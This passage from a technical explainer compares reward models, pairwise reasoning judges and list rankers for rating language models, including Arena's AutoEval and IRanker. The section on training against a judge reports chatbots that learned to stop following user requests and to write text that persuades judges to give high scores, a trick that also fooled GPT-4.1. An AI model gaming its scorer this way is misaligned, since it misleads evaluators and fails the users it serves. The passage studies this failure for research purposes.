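3. The reward model scores both answers, and Arena turns the difference into a soft vote, a probability between 0 and 1.
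4. Arena combines the soft votes with the human votes on all the other models and fits the ratings.

Both answers in step 3 respond to the same prompt, so the unknown constant for that prompt cancels. Suppose the new answer scores 1.2 and the old one 0.8. The gap is 0.4, so the soft vote is σ(0.4) = 0.60, which the fit counts as 60% of a win and 40% of a loss. If every battle had this result, the new model would rate about 70 points above its opponent. If Arena instead rounded each soft vote to a win, the new model would win every battle, and the fit would raise its rating without limit.

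The human votes in step 4 keep the other models' scores fixed, so the new score is on the same scale as the live leaderboard. This works only if the soft votes match the real shares of human votes. If the reward model's gaps were all twice as large as they should be, the 70-point lead would become 139 points. Prompted judges need a similar correction before their scores can be used as ratings.

Arena also runs AutoEval on its vision, image-generation and code leaderboards. For image generation, it trained a separate reward model on more than 3 million pairs. On MMRB2, a benchmark from Meta, that model scored over 9 points higher than the next-best model that scores images one at a time.

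### How close the scores come to the votes

Arena tested the text version by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and using it to rate models released later, so it can't have seen votes on the models it was rating. The AutoEval ranking correlated at more than 0.98 with the ranking from live votes, and most scores fell well within the confidence intervals of the live scores. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15.

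If the correlation of 0.98 is a Spearman correlation over 40 models, a typical model could still be about two places out of position. A correlation this high is also easier to reach when the models differ widely, as most pairs in a group of 40 probably do.

Predicting single votes is much harder than ranking models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models and prompted judges on 16,038 Arena battles between 20 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as a judge, agreed with the voter in 67.3% of the battles that had a winner, yet its ranking of the 20 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.967 with the human ranking. Many of the errors cancel out over the roughly 1,600 battles per model. Some disagreement is also unavoidable, because if voters split 70 to 30 on a pair, even the best possible predictor will get 30% of their votes wrong.

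In that 2024 test, the best prompted judges scored slightly higher than the best reward model, which scored 66.6%. Arena's newer reward model, by contrast, predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than the prompted judges Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Arena doesn't give the underlying accuracies, so the 8–10% could be a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. If those judges predicted two-thirds of votes correctly, the reward model would predict roughly 72% to 77% correctly.

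The comparison favored the reward model in two ways. The reward model had been trained on votes from the same site, whereas the judges had to infer those voters' preferences. GPT-5 was also no longer OpenAI's newest model, since Arena had added GPT-5.6 Sol to its agent leaderboard more than two weeks before the launch. The result is still good evidence that training on many votes works better than giving a model a general instruction to judge well, at least for predicting more votes of the same kind.

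### Why the votes are hard to learn

The first difficulty Arena lists is that users' preferences change over time. Older votes have broader coverage and are more stable, but recent votes show what users expect now, so Arena has to train on both. Its test covers at most three months, from the end of April to the launch at the end of July. It is unknown how quickly the scores become outdated after that, and a builder who trains a reward model once and uses it for a year has no comparable evidence.

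The models are also getting closer in quality. Obvious failures have become rarer, so a reward model's ability to spot them is less useful. Votes between two strong models split almost evenly, so the reward model needs a great many votes to learn the small difference between them.

Votes are also ambiguous because users want different things. Some prefer a short answer and others want every detail, so the same pair of answers can get opposite votes even when both voters are careful. Arena concludes that a reward model has to handle ties and calibration explicitly, but doesn't give the formula it uses.

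In a long conversation, the final vote may reflect something a model did several turns earlier. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary chats into battles partway through, which brings in longer and harder prompts. A reward model trained on these raw votes could learn their position and same-company biases as part of quality. One remedy is to add the leaderboard's correction to the loss, as σ(r(A) − r(B) + b), where b accounts for the bias and is dropped after training. Votes on long conversations are also scarce. On one version of Arena's multi-turn leaderboard, the top model had 605 votes and a margin of ±25 points, so the human ratings are too imprecise to test an automatic score closely.

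Code is hard to score because correctness, technical quality, the look of the interface and the experience of using it all matter, and reading the program may not reveal any of these reliably. Frick and colleagues gave reward models from 2024 pairs of solutions to the same programming problem, one working and one faulty. The best model chose the working solution 74% of the time, and two, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4, did worse than chance. In a newer approach, an agent opens the finished application and tries it out. In November 2026 Arena reported that this raised results from 55.4% to 75.5% when a system generates several attempts and keeps the best.

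### Close pairs and models tuned to the scorer

The AutoEval test's biggest limitation is at the top of the leaderboard, where the models' scores are closest. The top ten models on Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November form 45 pairs. In 29 of them, the two models are no more than 10 points apart, so the 90% figure doesn't apply. Only 11 pairs are more than 15 points apart, and all of them include the first- or second-placed model.

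Arena says that live voting can't distinguish models within 5 points of each other either, and it publishes no accuracy figures for gaps between 5 and 10 points. Some of AutoEval's apparent mistakes may be errors in the human ratings. But if the reward model overstates a new model's win rate by 1.4 percentage points, the rating will be 10 points too high no matter how many prompts are used.

A high rank correlation is also little help in predicting what happens when developers train a model to get high scores from the scorer. Frick and colleagues tested this directly by tuning nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers tuned its copy of Llama to prefer the top-scored answer to another of the 16. They then put the nine copies and three unmodified Llama models on Arena, where the group received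 12,190 human votes.

The best copy scored 1216, up from 1178 for the original. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, although the differences were within the margin of error. How well a reward model had ranked the 20 existing models barely predicted how good its copy of Llama became. The best predictor was accuracy on single votes, especially in the reward model's weakest categories. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit any weak spot in the reward model during training, and that a correlation across whole models hides such spots by averaging over them. The experiment used one small base model and one training method, so the exact correlations may not hold for others.

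Tuning on votes can also produce real gains. In October 2026 Arena described a method that combines 5 million of its votes with written criteria. The method lifted the image generator FLUX.2-dev to second place on the live leaderboard, where people do the voting. When a model tuned this way gets a high automatic score, part of the score is deserved and part may come from habits that the reward model overvalues. The published AutoEval results don't separate models tuned on votes from the rest, so they can't show how much of the score comes from those habits.

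Arena recommends AutoEval for shortlisting the most promising models before a full live evaluation. The laboratory with ten versions of one model could safely use it to discard a version that trails by 30 points. But if the laboratory tuned all ten with a reward model trained on Arena's votes, the version with the highest automatic score may be the one that benefits most from the scorer's mistakes. The laboratory would do better to send several of the top versions to human voters.

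## Training a model to compare two answers and give reasons

A reward model returns a number with no explanation. A judge can instead write an assessment of both answers before giving a verdict. Because it writes one token at a time, later parts of the assessment can build on earlier ones. For example, it can solve a math problem itself and then check two proposed solutions against its own result.

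In an example from *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A is a bare list of eleven symptoms, and answer B explains seven. The RM-R1 judge first writes its criteria: accuracy 40%, completeness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. It then writes that two symptoms on A's list, skin lesions and vision loss, aren't typical of the disease, and picks B. Another judge, trained without RM-R1's first training stage, leaves accuracy out of its criteria and picks A for its wide range of symptoms and clear layout.

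Earlier judges learned by imitation. For *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) trained one model to score answers and another to compare them, both on feedback written by GPT-4, and then merged the two. Newer judges learn mainly by reinforcement learning, where the reward depends on the verdict and not on how the assessment is worded.

### The training recipe

1. The developers collect pairs of answers in which they already know the better one.
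2. The judge writes several different assessments of each pair. RM-R1 writes seven.
3. A simple program reads the verdict at the end of each assessment and rewards the correct ones.
4. In some systems the judge also sees the pair in the opposite order, and it loses the reward if its verdict flips.
5. The training software adjusts the judge's weights to make the rewarded assessments more likely.

The usual method for the last step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each assessment with the others on the same pair:

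advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose five of seven assessments reach the right verdict and get a reward of 1, while the other two get 0. The advantage is 0.63 for each correct assessment and −1.58 for each wrong one. The update makes every token in an assessment more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all seven are right or all seven are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

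Giving wrong verdicts a reward of −1 instead of 0 leaves these advantages unchanged, because the formula subtracts the average and divides by the spread. When Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges both ways in *J1*, however, the results differed by up to 6.3 percentage points on a test with 205 pairs. If they used the standard formula, most of that difference is probably due to chance, which is a reason to distrust small gaps between judges on small tests.

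The reward depends only on the verdict, so a judge can earn it with bad reasons. One of the two errors that RM-R1's judge found in answer A was not an error, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss. In training, that assessment would still have earned the full reward. A developer can check the written reasons, but a correct verdict doesn't show that the reasons are true.

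### Verdicts that flip when the answers are swapped

If a judge sees each pair of answers in both orders and always picks the first, it is right in one order and gets half the available reward without comparing the answers. Whitehouse and colleagues removed this incentive by rewarding the judge only when it is right in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer then gets no reward, and one that guesses at random gets a quarter of the available reward on average.

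They tested 8-billion-parameter judges on pairs of answers to questions with known solutions. In the table, "right" and "wrong" mean in both orders for the pairwise judges, and the last column is the remainder:

| Judge | Right | Verdict flips or scores tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, before training | 30.2% | 44.1% | 25.7% |
| Pairwise, trained on both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% |
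| Pairwise, with the consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% |
| Pointwise, trained on the same pairs | 53.8% | 9.4% | 36.8% |

The consistency reward cut flips by about 8 points. About 5 of those points went to pairs judged correctly in both orders and 3 to pairs judged wrongly in both, so the judge grew more consistent without becoming much more accurate. If a flip or a tie counts as half a correct verdict, the three trained judges score practically the same, at 57.5%, 58.3% and 58.5%. The pointwise judge looks far better in the first column because it scores each answer separately and so can't flip.

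Flips are more common on hard questions, and Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, interpret them as a sign that the judge is guessing. They also modified GRPO to correct this. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer and writes four assessments for each order of the answers. If GRPO treats the two orders as separate groups, one group is entirely right and the other entirely wrong, so every advantage is zero and training doesn't correct the bias. Xu and colleagues add a second advantage, computed over all eight assessments, without increasing the total number of assessments. The four right ones get +1 and the four wrong ones −1, so the judge learns to stop favoring the first position. Their 7-billion-parameter judge beat GPT-4o by 6.7% on tests of judging reasoning problems.

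Ordinary reinforcement learning alone does little to reduce position bias. In *ConsistRM* (2026), it raised a judge's consistency score by 1.4, while a method that also trains for consistency raised the score by 5.3. Even J1's 70-billion-parameter judge, trained on both orders but without the consistency reward, reversed 22% of its verdicts on the questions with known solutions. The laboratory with ten versions of a model would still have to submit every pair twice, once in each order.

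### Where three judges got their labels

J1, RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM all date from spring 2025. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM. RewardBench, the test in the last column, has about 3,000 pairs of answers, and random guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Built on | Source of the labels | Reward | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
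| J1 | Llama 3.3 70B | 22,000 synthetic pairs | 1 for the right verdict, otherwise 0 | 93.3% |
| RM-R1 | Qwen 2.5 32B | About 72,000 pairs from public collections | 1 for the right verdict, otherwise −1 | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Gemma 2 27B | 237,000 examples of preference data | 1 if the best answer gets the top score, otherwise −1 | 86.0% |

J1's training data included no human votes. For 17,000 prompts from real chats, a language model created the worse answer by slightly altering the prompt and answering the altered version, so the answer was fluent but addressed the wrong question. For 5,000 math problems, the worse answer was one with a wrong result. Such pairs are easy to produce, and the better answer is nearly always clear, but they train the judge to detect errors rather than to predict users' preferences.

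Chen and colleagues had to clean the public data before training RM-R1. In roughly 30% of the largest collection, every rejected answer contained a formatting marker that the accepted answers lacked, so a judge trained on that part could have earned full reward by looking for the marker. Before reinforcement learning, RM-R1 learned to imitate about 8,700 assessments written by stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts and reached the wrong verdict in about a quarter of them. OpenAI's o3 then rewrote those, given the correct verdicts.

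DeepSeek-GRM writes principles for each prompt, critiques the answers against them and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. It can assess one answer, two or a whole set. Adding up the scores from many sampled assessments makes ties rare, since with 32 samples an answer's total can be anything from 32 to 320. Repetition doesn't help a standard reward model, which gives an answer the same score every time. DeepSeek-GRM's average score on four benchmarks rose from 67.9 with one sampled assessment to 71.0 with 32, and to 72.8 when a second model discarded the less reliable half.

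These judges did less well at predicting human votes. On 10,200 Chatbot Arena votes collected by Frick and colleagues, J1's training raised accuracy only from 65.9% to 66.3%, although it added 7 points on questions with known answers. DeepSeek-GRM predicted 64.7% of the votes, while a standard reward model that DeepSeek built on the same base model and compatible data predicted 68.3%. The standard model also did better on questions with known answers, but it was 4 points worse on RewardBench and 11 points worse on RMB, a broad test of helpfulness and harmlessness. On this evidence, a builder who wants to reproduce Arena's leaderboard has little reason to use a judge that writes assessments.

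### Does the reasoning help?

The three systems differ in data and size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, each with and without a reasoning step.

The 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 79.1% to 89.7% with reasoning. Nearly all of the gain came from two of the four categories, reasoning problems (77% to 96%) and difficult chat questions (60% to 79%). The model already scored 95% on ordinary chat and gained one point there.

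Adding the reasoning step multiplied computation by 1.8. Showing the model seven worked examples instead multiplied it by about 8 and added only 4.5 points. These figures count arithmetic operations, but a model writes its tokens one after another, so the reasoning step probably increases the user's wait by more than a factor of 1.8.

Reasoning also made the judge's verdicts less sensitive to irrelevant changes. Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, padded the worse one with extra words, or added a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred one of them. With reasoning, the share of consistent verdicts rose from about 85% to 91%, averaged over six such changes, and from 83% to 91% when only the order was swapped.

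There were two exceptions. On safety questions, a written checklist without reasoning scored 95%, against 88% for reasoning without a checklist, probably because safety judgments depend on a policy that can't be derived by reasoning alone. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on safety and difficult chat questions even with reasoning.

These models had no special training as judges, and such training narrows the gap. Chen and colleagues trained a version of their 32-billion-parameter judge, RM-R1, on the same data to give only the verdict. It averaged 77.4% over three benchmarks, compared with 81.2% for RM-R1. On RewardBench alone, the difference was half a percentage point.

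### The price of comparing pairs

Comparing every pair of n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so going from ten answers to twenty raises the number from 45 to 190. If the model instead scores each answer separately, the number of scores only doubles, from 10 to 20.

Written assessments make each comparison require more computation. J1's 8-billion-parameter pairwise judges generated about 500 tokens per comparison, and the pointwise judge generated 300 to 400 per answer. For the laboratory's ten versions and 500 prompts, comparing every pair in both orders would take about 22 million tokens, while scoring each answer once would take under 2 million.

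The amount of computation matters even more when the judge supplies the rewards for training another model, because it must then assess new answers at every step. With eight answers per prompt, a pointwise judge gives eight scores, but a pairwise judge makes 28 comparisons, or 56 if it compares each pair in both orders. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise judge on the same hardware. They therefore ran most of their experiments with pointwise judges.

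### What happens when a model trains against the judge

In that study, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether a judge that does well on benchmarks is also good for training other models. Human graders would have had to assess new answers throughout training, so the researchers instead chose one strong model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge and treated its scores from 0 to 9 as the truth.

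The researchers used about 164,000 of the gold-standard judge's scores to train smaller judges from Qwen 3 models. Some learned to give a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning, which gave a higher reward the closer their score was to the gold-standard judge's. The researchers then used these smaller judges to train three chatbots of 4 to 8 billion parameters. At intervals, the gold-standard judge scored the chatbots' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

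Almost all of the chatbots ended up with nearly perfect scores from the judge that trained them. The gold-standard scores depended on the kind of judge:

| Judge used for training | Agreement with the gold standard | Chatbots' final gold-standard scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a checklist for each prompt | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
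| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | High |

(Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and gives partial credit for near misses. A perfect judge would score 100.)

Chatbots trained with the judges that didn't reason had gold-standard scores that rose at first and then collapsed, because the chatbots had found answers that only their own judge overrated. Larger judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. A judge's agreement on ordinary answers didn't predict whether it would fail. The judge with the highest agreement in the table failed, and the one with the lowest produced chatbots with high scores.

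The high scores in the last two rows did not reflect better answers. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from the Llama 3.1 8B chatbot trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. It had learned instead to write text that persuades a judge to give a high score. The researchers rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to warn against this, but the judge still gave high scores.

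The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in the training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The chatbot won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons, which put it above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3, a far stronger model, but it scored only 39% on the hard prompts. Another copy of Llama, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, also learned to tailor its answers to the judge. It scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on hard prompts, nearly level with o3 on both.

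Training a judge to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning may have given it the same weaknesses as well as the same skill. A chatbot that exploits a shared weakness gets high scores from both judges. This would explain why the judges trained without imitation produced chatbots that only their own judge rated highly. The study had no human gold standard, so it can't show whether a reasoning judge trained on people's votes would lead to better answers.

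A ranker that is accurate on ordinary answers can fail on answers optimized to score well with it. The agreement test used 738 examples from ordinary models, so it would almost certainly miss a weakness that affects one answer in 100,000. A chatbot produces more than a million answers during training, which reinforces the ones that score well, so it can find a weakness that rare and then exploit it in every answer.

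Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest training judges on such answers and combining several judges, but they tested neither. The GPT-4.1 result shows that if the laboratory tuned its ten versions with one judge, ranking them with another company's judge may not be enough. Someone should also read a few dozen answers from the winning version, since the Llama chatbot's trick appeared so consistently that a reader would have noticed it almost immediately.

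## Training one model to order a whole list

A list ranker orders all the candidates at once, which avoids the 45 comparisons that a pairwise judge needs for ten answers. It is hard to train, partly because it has to find a good order among the 3,628,800 possible for ten answers. Most datasets also mark only one candidate as right, such as the film a viewer watched next or the passage that answers a question. That candidate comes first in 362,880 of the possible orders, and the data don't show which of these is best.

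*R1-Ranker* (Feng, Hua and colleagues, October 2025), a revision of *IRanker*, tries two designs, DRanker and IRanker. Both start from Qwen 2.5 3B, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters, and write out their reasoning before they answer. They learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method related to GRPO that uses a second network's prediction of the reward where GRPO uses a group average.

### Writing the whole list

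DRanker writes the complete order in one go. Its reward is

1 / (position of the marked candidate) + (F1 − 1)

where F1 measures the overlap between the written list and the real candidates. It equals 1 when the list contains every candidate and nothing else. Suppose DRanker puts the marked model second out of ten, leaves out two others and invents one. The list then has nine entries, eight of them real, so F1 is 2 × 8 / (9 + 10) = 0.84 and the reward is 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34. Moving the marked model up to first place would add 0.5, while repairing the list would add only 0.16.

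The penalty didn't solve the problem. In one published example, DRanker had 20 films to rank but wrote only 18 lines. It listed *West Side Story* three times and *From Russia with Love* twice, though the second film can't have been a candidate because the viewer had already seen it. The marked film, *Lassie*, is both fourth and sixteenth.

### Removing the worst candidate

IRanker only has to name the worst candidate at each step. The software removes that candidate and asks again about the rest, and the final ranking is the reverse of the removal order. Each removal earns a reward of 0 if it removes the marked candidate and 1 otherwise.

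This example uses the question "What city did Super Bowl 50 take place in?" and four of the ten models in the routing data. The marked model is LLaMA-3 8B, one of the cheapest. Feng and colleagues show one real round for this question, in which IRanker removes Qwen-1.5 72B. The other rounds here are invented.

| Round | Models left | Removed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLaMA-3 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, NousResearch 34B, Qwen-1.5 72B | Qwen-1.5 72B | 1 |
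| 2 | LLaMA-3 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, NousResearch 34B | NousResearch 34B | 1 |
| 3 | LLaMA-3 8B, Mixtral 8x7B | Mixtral 8x7B | 1 |

The ranking is LLaMA-3, Mixtral, NousResearch, Qwen. If IRanker had removed LLaMA-3 in round 2, that round would have earned 0 and the marked model would have finished third.

Choosing among at most ten options in each round is far easier than picking one order out of millions. But a mistake in any round can't be undone, so a ranker that keeps the marked model 95% of the time in each round will still lose it 37% of the time over nine rounds.

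Removal is also slower. For five passages, Feng and colleagues report that IRanker takes about twice as long as DRanker, but they let IRanker stop as soon as it has removed the marked passage. A real user wouldn't know which passage that is, so IRanker would have to run all four rounds. At the reported 0.23 seconds per round, that would take 0.92 seconds, about three times as long as DRanker's single 0.29-second pass.

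### What the reward leaves out

In the example, IRanker would have earned 1, 1, 1 for removing Qwen, NousResearch and Mixtral in any of the six possible orders. DRanker's reward depends only on the marked candidate's position and whether the list is complete, so neither reward teaches the ranker that Mixtral is better than Qwen.

Training can still affect the rest of the order indirectly. The ranker is rarely sure which model is the marked one, so it gets the most reward by removing the model least likely to be it. This sorts the models by their chance of being the best, which can differ a lot from sorting them by quality. Suppose model B comes second on every coding prompt, while model C comes first on one prompt in ten and last on the other nine. A ranker that maximizes this reward places C above B, although B is the better choice nine times in ten. This matters little if the ranker is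 only used to pick a winner, but it would make a leaderboard wrong.

For routing, Feng and colleagues could have ranked all ten models on each query, because they scored each model with a weighted sum of effectiveness and cost. Instead, they labeled the highest-scoring model as correct and treated the other nine as equally wrong.

### Results on nine tasks

Feng and colleagues trained one DRanker and one IRanker, each on nine datasets together. Three datasets cover recommendation (which film, album or video game a customer will choose next), three cover routing (which language model suits a query), and three cover passage ranking (which passage answers a search). The routing datasets differ in how much weight they give to price. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank times 100. The "random" column is calculated from the average for a random order of n candidates, which is (1 + 1/2 + … +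 1/n) / n.

| Task | Candidates | Random | DRanker | Untrained 3B, removing | Untrained 7B, removing | IRanker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 20 | 18.0 | 18.7 | 22.0 | 22.1 | 34.7 |
| Music | 20 | 18.0 | 15.7 | 22.0 | 23.4 | 29.2 |
| Games | 20 | 18.0 | 15.8 | 29.5 | 33.1 | 42.5 |
| Routing, performance first | 10 | 29.3 | 20.6 | 20.9 | 19.1 | 23.6 |
| Routing, balanced | 10 | 29.3 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 26.1 | 24.4 |
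| Routing, cost first | 10 | 29.3 | 9.1 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 30.4 |
| Passages | 5 | 45.7 | 43.9 | 57.7 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| Passages | 7 | 37.0 | 22.9 | 43.5 | 50.9 | 53.2 |
| Passages | 9 | 31.4 | 16.1 | 39.4 | 48.7 | 50.0 |

IRanker beats an untrained model more than twice its size on seven of the nine tasks. Removing candidates one at a time and training with reinforcement learning both contribute to its performance. The untrained 3B model averages 30 over the nine tasks when it removes candidates, compared with 17 when it writes whole lists. Reinforcement learning raises the removal version's average by 9 points, to 39, but the whole-list version's by only about 3.

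Model size still matters more than this training. Llama 3.1 70B, which was not trained to rank but uses the same removal format, beats IRanker on eight of the nine tasks and scores 47 on films. RankLLaMA, an 8-billion-parameter model built to rank passages, beats IRanker on all three passage tasks.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether ranking skill carries over to new kinds of task, by training on two kinds and testing on the third. These rankers beat the untrained 3B model on seven of nine tasks, mostly by a few points. Training on all nine tasks also changed abilities unrelated to ranking. IRanker's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 64% to 74%, but its score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, fell from 53% to 46%.

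### Chance-level results when the candidates are language models

IRanker scores far above a random ranker on recommendations and passages. For films, it scores 34.7, while a random ranker would almost always score within a point of 18 over the roughly 2,500 test cases.

Routing is the only one of the three areas in which IRanker ranks language models. Its scores there are 23.6, 24.4 and 30.4, while a random order scores 29.3. Each routing test has 153 cases, so the standard error of a random ranker's score is 2.1 points, and 95% of random rankers would score between 25.1 and 33.5. IRanker's cost-first score of 30.4 is well inside that range, and the other two are slightly below it.

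A second measure in the same paper, nDCG@10, supports the same conclusion. With one marked candidate, it equals 1 / log₂(1 + position). On the same scale as before, IRanker scores 41.1, 41.5 and 45.9, while a random order of ten averages 45.4.

These numbers don't prove that IRanker chooses worse than chance. Feng and colleagues use the standard definition of mean reciprocal rank, and their software matches each output to a candidate by name or similar spelling, but they don't state what happens when nothing matches. The untrained 3B model, writing whole lists, scores exactly 10.00 on all three routing tasks, which is the score for putting the marked model last every time. The marked models differ between the tasks, so a ranker is unlikely to do this by choice, and the software probably assigns last place to a marked model it can't find. If some of IRanker's outputs also failed to match,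 its score would fall below chance because of formatting. (DRanker's 9.1 is lower than even last place would give and doesn't fit the nDCG reported beside it, so it is probably a misprint.) As scored, IRanker shows no ability to predict which language model will do best.

The task may partly explain the weak results. On the performance-first data, no method in the paper scores above 29.3, including three purpose-built routers and the 70B model. On the cost-first data, the 70B model scores 43.9, clearly above chance. The ranker reads a price and a one-line description of each candidate, such as "concise summaries" or "deep reasoning". The price is a good indication of which model is better value, but the descriptions are little help in predicting which one will answer a given question best.

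The labels are also questionable. For "Where was Super Bowl 50 held?", the label in the performance-first setting is Mistral 7B. Most of the ten models presumably know the answer, so the label may rest on a tiny difference in score. The instructions make the task even harder because they describe the scenario as "analyzing a set of sales data", whatever the query, and signal the cost-first setting by asking for a quick summary of the trends.

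IRanker's reasoning on that question finally chooses to remove LLaMA-2, but its answer removes Mistral 7B and receives no reward. In a passage-ranking example, the reasoning calls passage 4, the marked one, the least relevant, but the answer removes passage 3 and receives the full reward. As with RM-R1, the reward does not depend on the reasoning, so training reinforces such mismatches whenever the answer is rewarded.

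### Learning from a full order

When the data contain a complete order, the Plackett–Luce model can use all of it. It extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to lists by filling the places from the top down. Each candidate has a score s, and its chance of taking the next place is its e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all the candidates still unplaced:

P(A, then B, then C) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B) + e^(s_C)) × e^(s_B) / (e^(s_B) + e^(s_C))

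The last place is certain and adds nothing. With two candidates, the formula is Bradley–Terry.

In the three-model leaderboard from the introduction, e^s was 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The order A, B, C then has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 0.38. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, 0.97. The reverse order has probability 1/7 × 2/6 = 0.05 and a loss of 3.04.

If the data mark only A, the loss has to stop after the first factor. This changes how a training step pushes the scores:

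| Candidate | Push when only A is marked | Push from the full order A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.43 | +0.43 |
| B | −0.29 | +0.05 |
| C | −0.14 | −0.48 |

With a single mark on A, the loss pushes B's score down twice as hard as C's, because B starts with the higher score. The full order instead raises B's score slightly and lowers C's sharply. Training on single marks can therefore undo a ranker's correct ordering of the runners-up.

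### Language Ranker

Some list rankers choose among several answers from one model, which is easier than predicting how different models will perform. *Language Ranker* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, October 2025) adds a ranker with fewer than 500,000 parameters to an existing chatbot. The chatbot writes ten answers to a prompt, and the ranker takes the hidden state at the end of each one, from a layer about 60% of the way up the network. It processes these ten states together with the prompt's hidden state and gives each answer a score. The ranker can be this small because the chatbot has already done most of the text processing.

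The labels mark each answer only as right or wrong, and the loss divides the target probability equally among the right ones. If four of the ten are right, each of those four gets a target of 25% and the rest get zero. If only one is right, the loss reduces to the first Plackett–Luce factor. The ranker learns to separate right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't learn to prefer a clear solution over a clumsy one that reaches the same result.

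In the table, "first answer" means taking the first one the chatbot writes, and the figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Chatbot and task | First answer | Reward model of the chatbot's size | Listwise ranker | Pointwise ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 25.1 | 45.1 | 46.3 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 41.9 | 52.9 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, calling software functions | 10.6 | 32.8 | 32.6 | 30.4 |
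| Qwen 2.5 32B, mathematics | 75.9 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 81.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, coding | 68.2 | 75.9 | 74.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, calling software functions | 65.2 | 73.6 | 72.8 | 72.4 |

The small ranker roughly matches a reward model thousands of times its size. On the coding task, it trained in 44 seconds on one GPU, while the Llama reward model took 24 minutes.

Considering the answers together helped little. Across three chatbots and three tasks, the listwise version beat the pointwise one five times and lost four times, and most of the gaps were under a point. When every answer is either right or wrong, comparing it with the others may not help much in judging it.

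A laboratory could use this method to pick the best of ten answers from one version of its model. To compare ten versions, it would have to pass all their answers through the same chatbot to get comparable hidden states, which would cancel much of the saving. Zhang and colleagues didn't test comparing versions this way.

### Newer list rankers

Search engineers have done the most work on rankers that write a whole list, and their results suggest that DRanker's failure is avoidable. *RLRank* trained a 1-billion-parameter model with GRPO to write out full rankings of documents. Training stalled at first because the sampled orders for a query often all earned the same reward. Partial credit fixed this, and the model reached an nDCG@10 of 0.854 after 515 steps, about 3% of a full training run.

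A ranker can be trained with few labels, and those labels can come from another model. In *REARANK*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used only 179 annotated examples to bring a 7-billion-parameter model to about the level of GPT-4. *ReasonRank* (2026) used labels from DeepSeek-R1, so its ranker partly learned that model's preferences.

It is less clear that a list ranker should write out its reasoning. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking*, dispute that explicit reasoning always helps and warn of "overthinking" in listwise rankers. A model may also give two different orders when it ranks the same list twice. *Beyond Sampling* (2026) reports better results from having the model write several lists, rank those lists again and combine the positions.

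*LRanker* (Feng, Lei and colleagues, 2026), the direct successor to IRanker, ranks candidates without generating text. It converts each candidate's description into a list of 1,024 numbers and groups similar candidates into clusters. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters takes the query and a summary of the clusters as input and produces another list of 1,024 numbers. A candidate's score is the inner product of its list and the model's, found by multiplying the numbers in the same position and adding the results. Because the software scores every candidate, the ranking can't omit or invent any. The method works on a catalogue of 6.8 million products.

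LRanker scores 37.0 on the music task and 31.4 on balanced routing, compared with IRanker's 29.2 and 24.4. The routing task is almost certainly the same ten-model task used in the IRanker paper, although the LRanker paper lists 20 candidates. Its 1,620 queries equal the earlier paper's 1,467 for training plus 153 for testing, and the routers' scores are the same, although two of the routers have swapped names. Chance would be 18 with 20 candidates, but with ten, LRanker is only 2 points above chance, or one standard error if the test again has 153 cases. LRanker's loss also uses a single marked candidate per query, so it too learns to pick the best candidate.

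### Data for a general ranker of models

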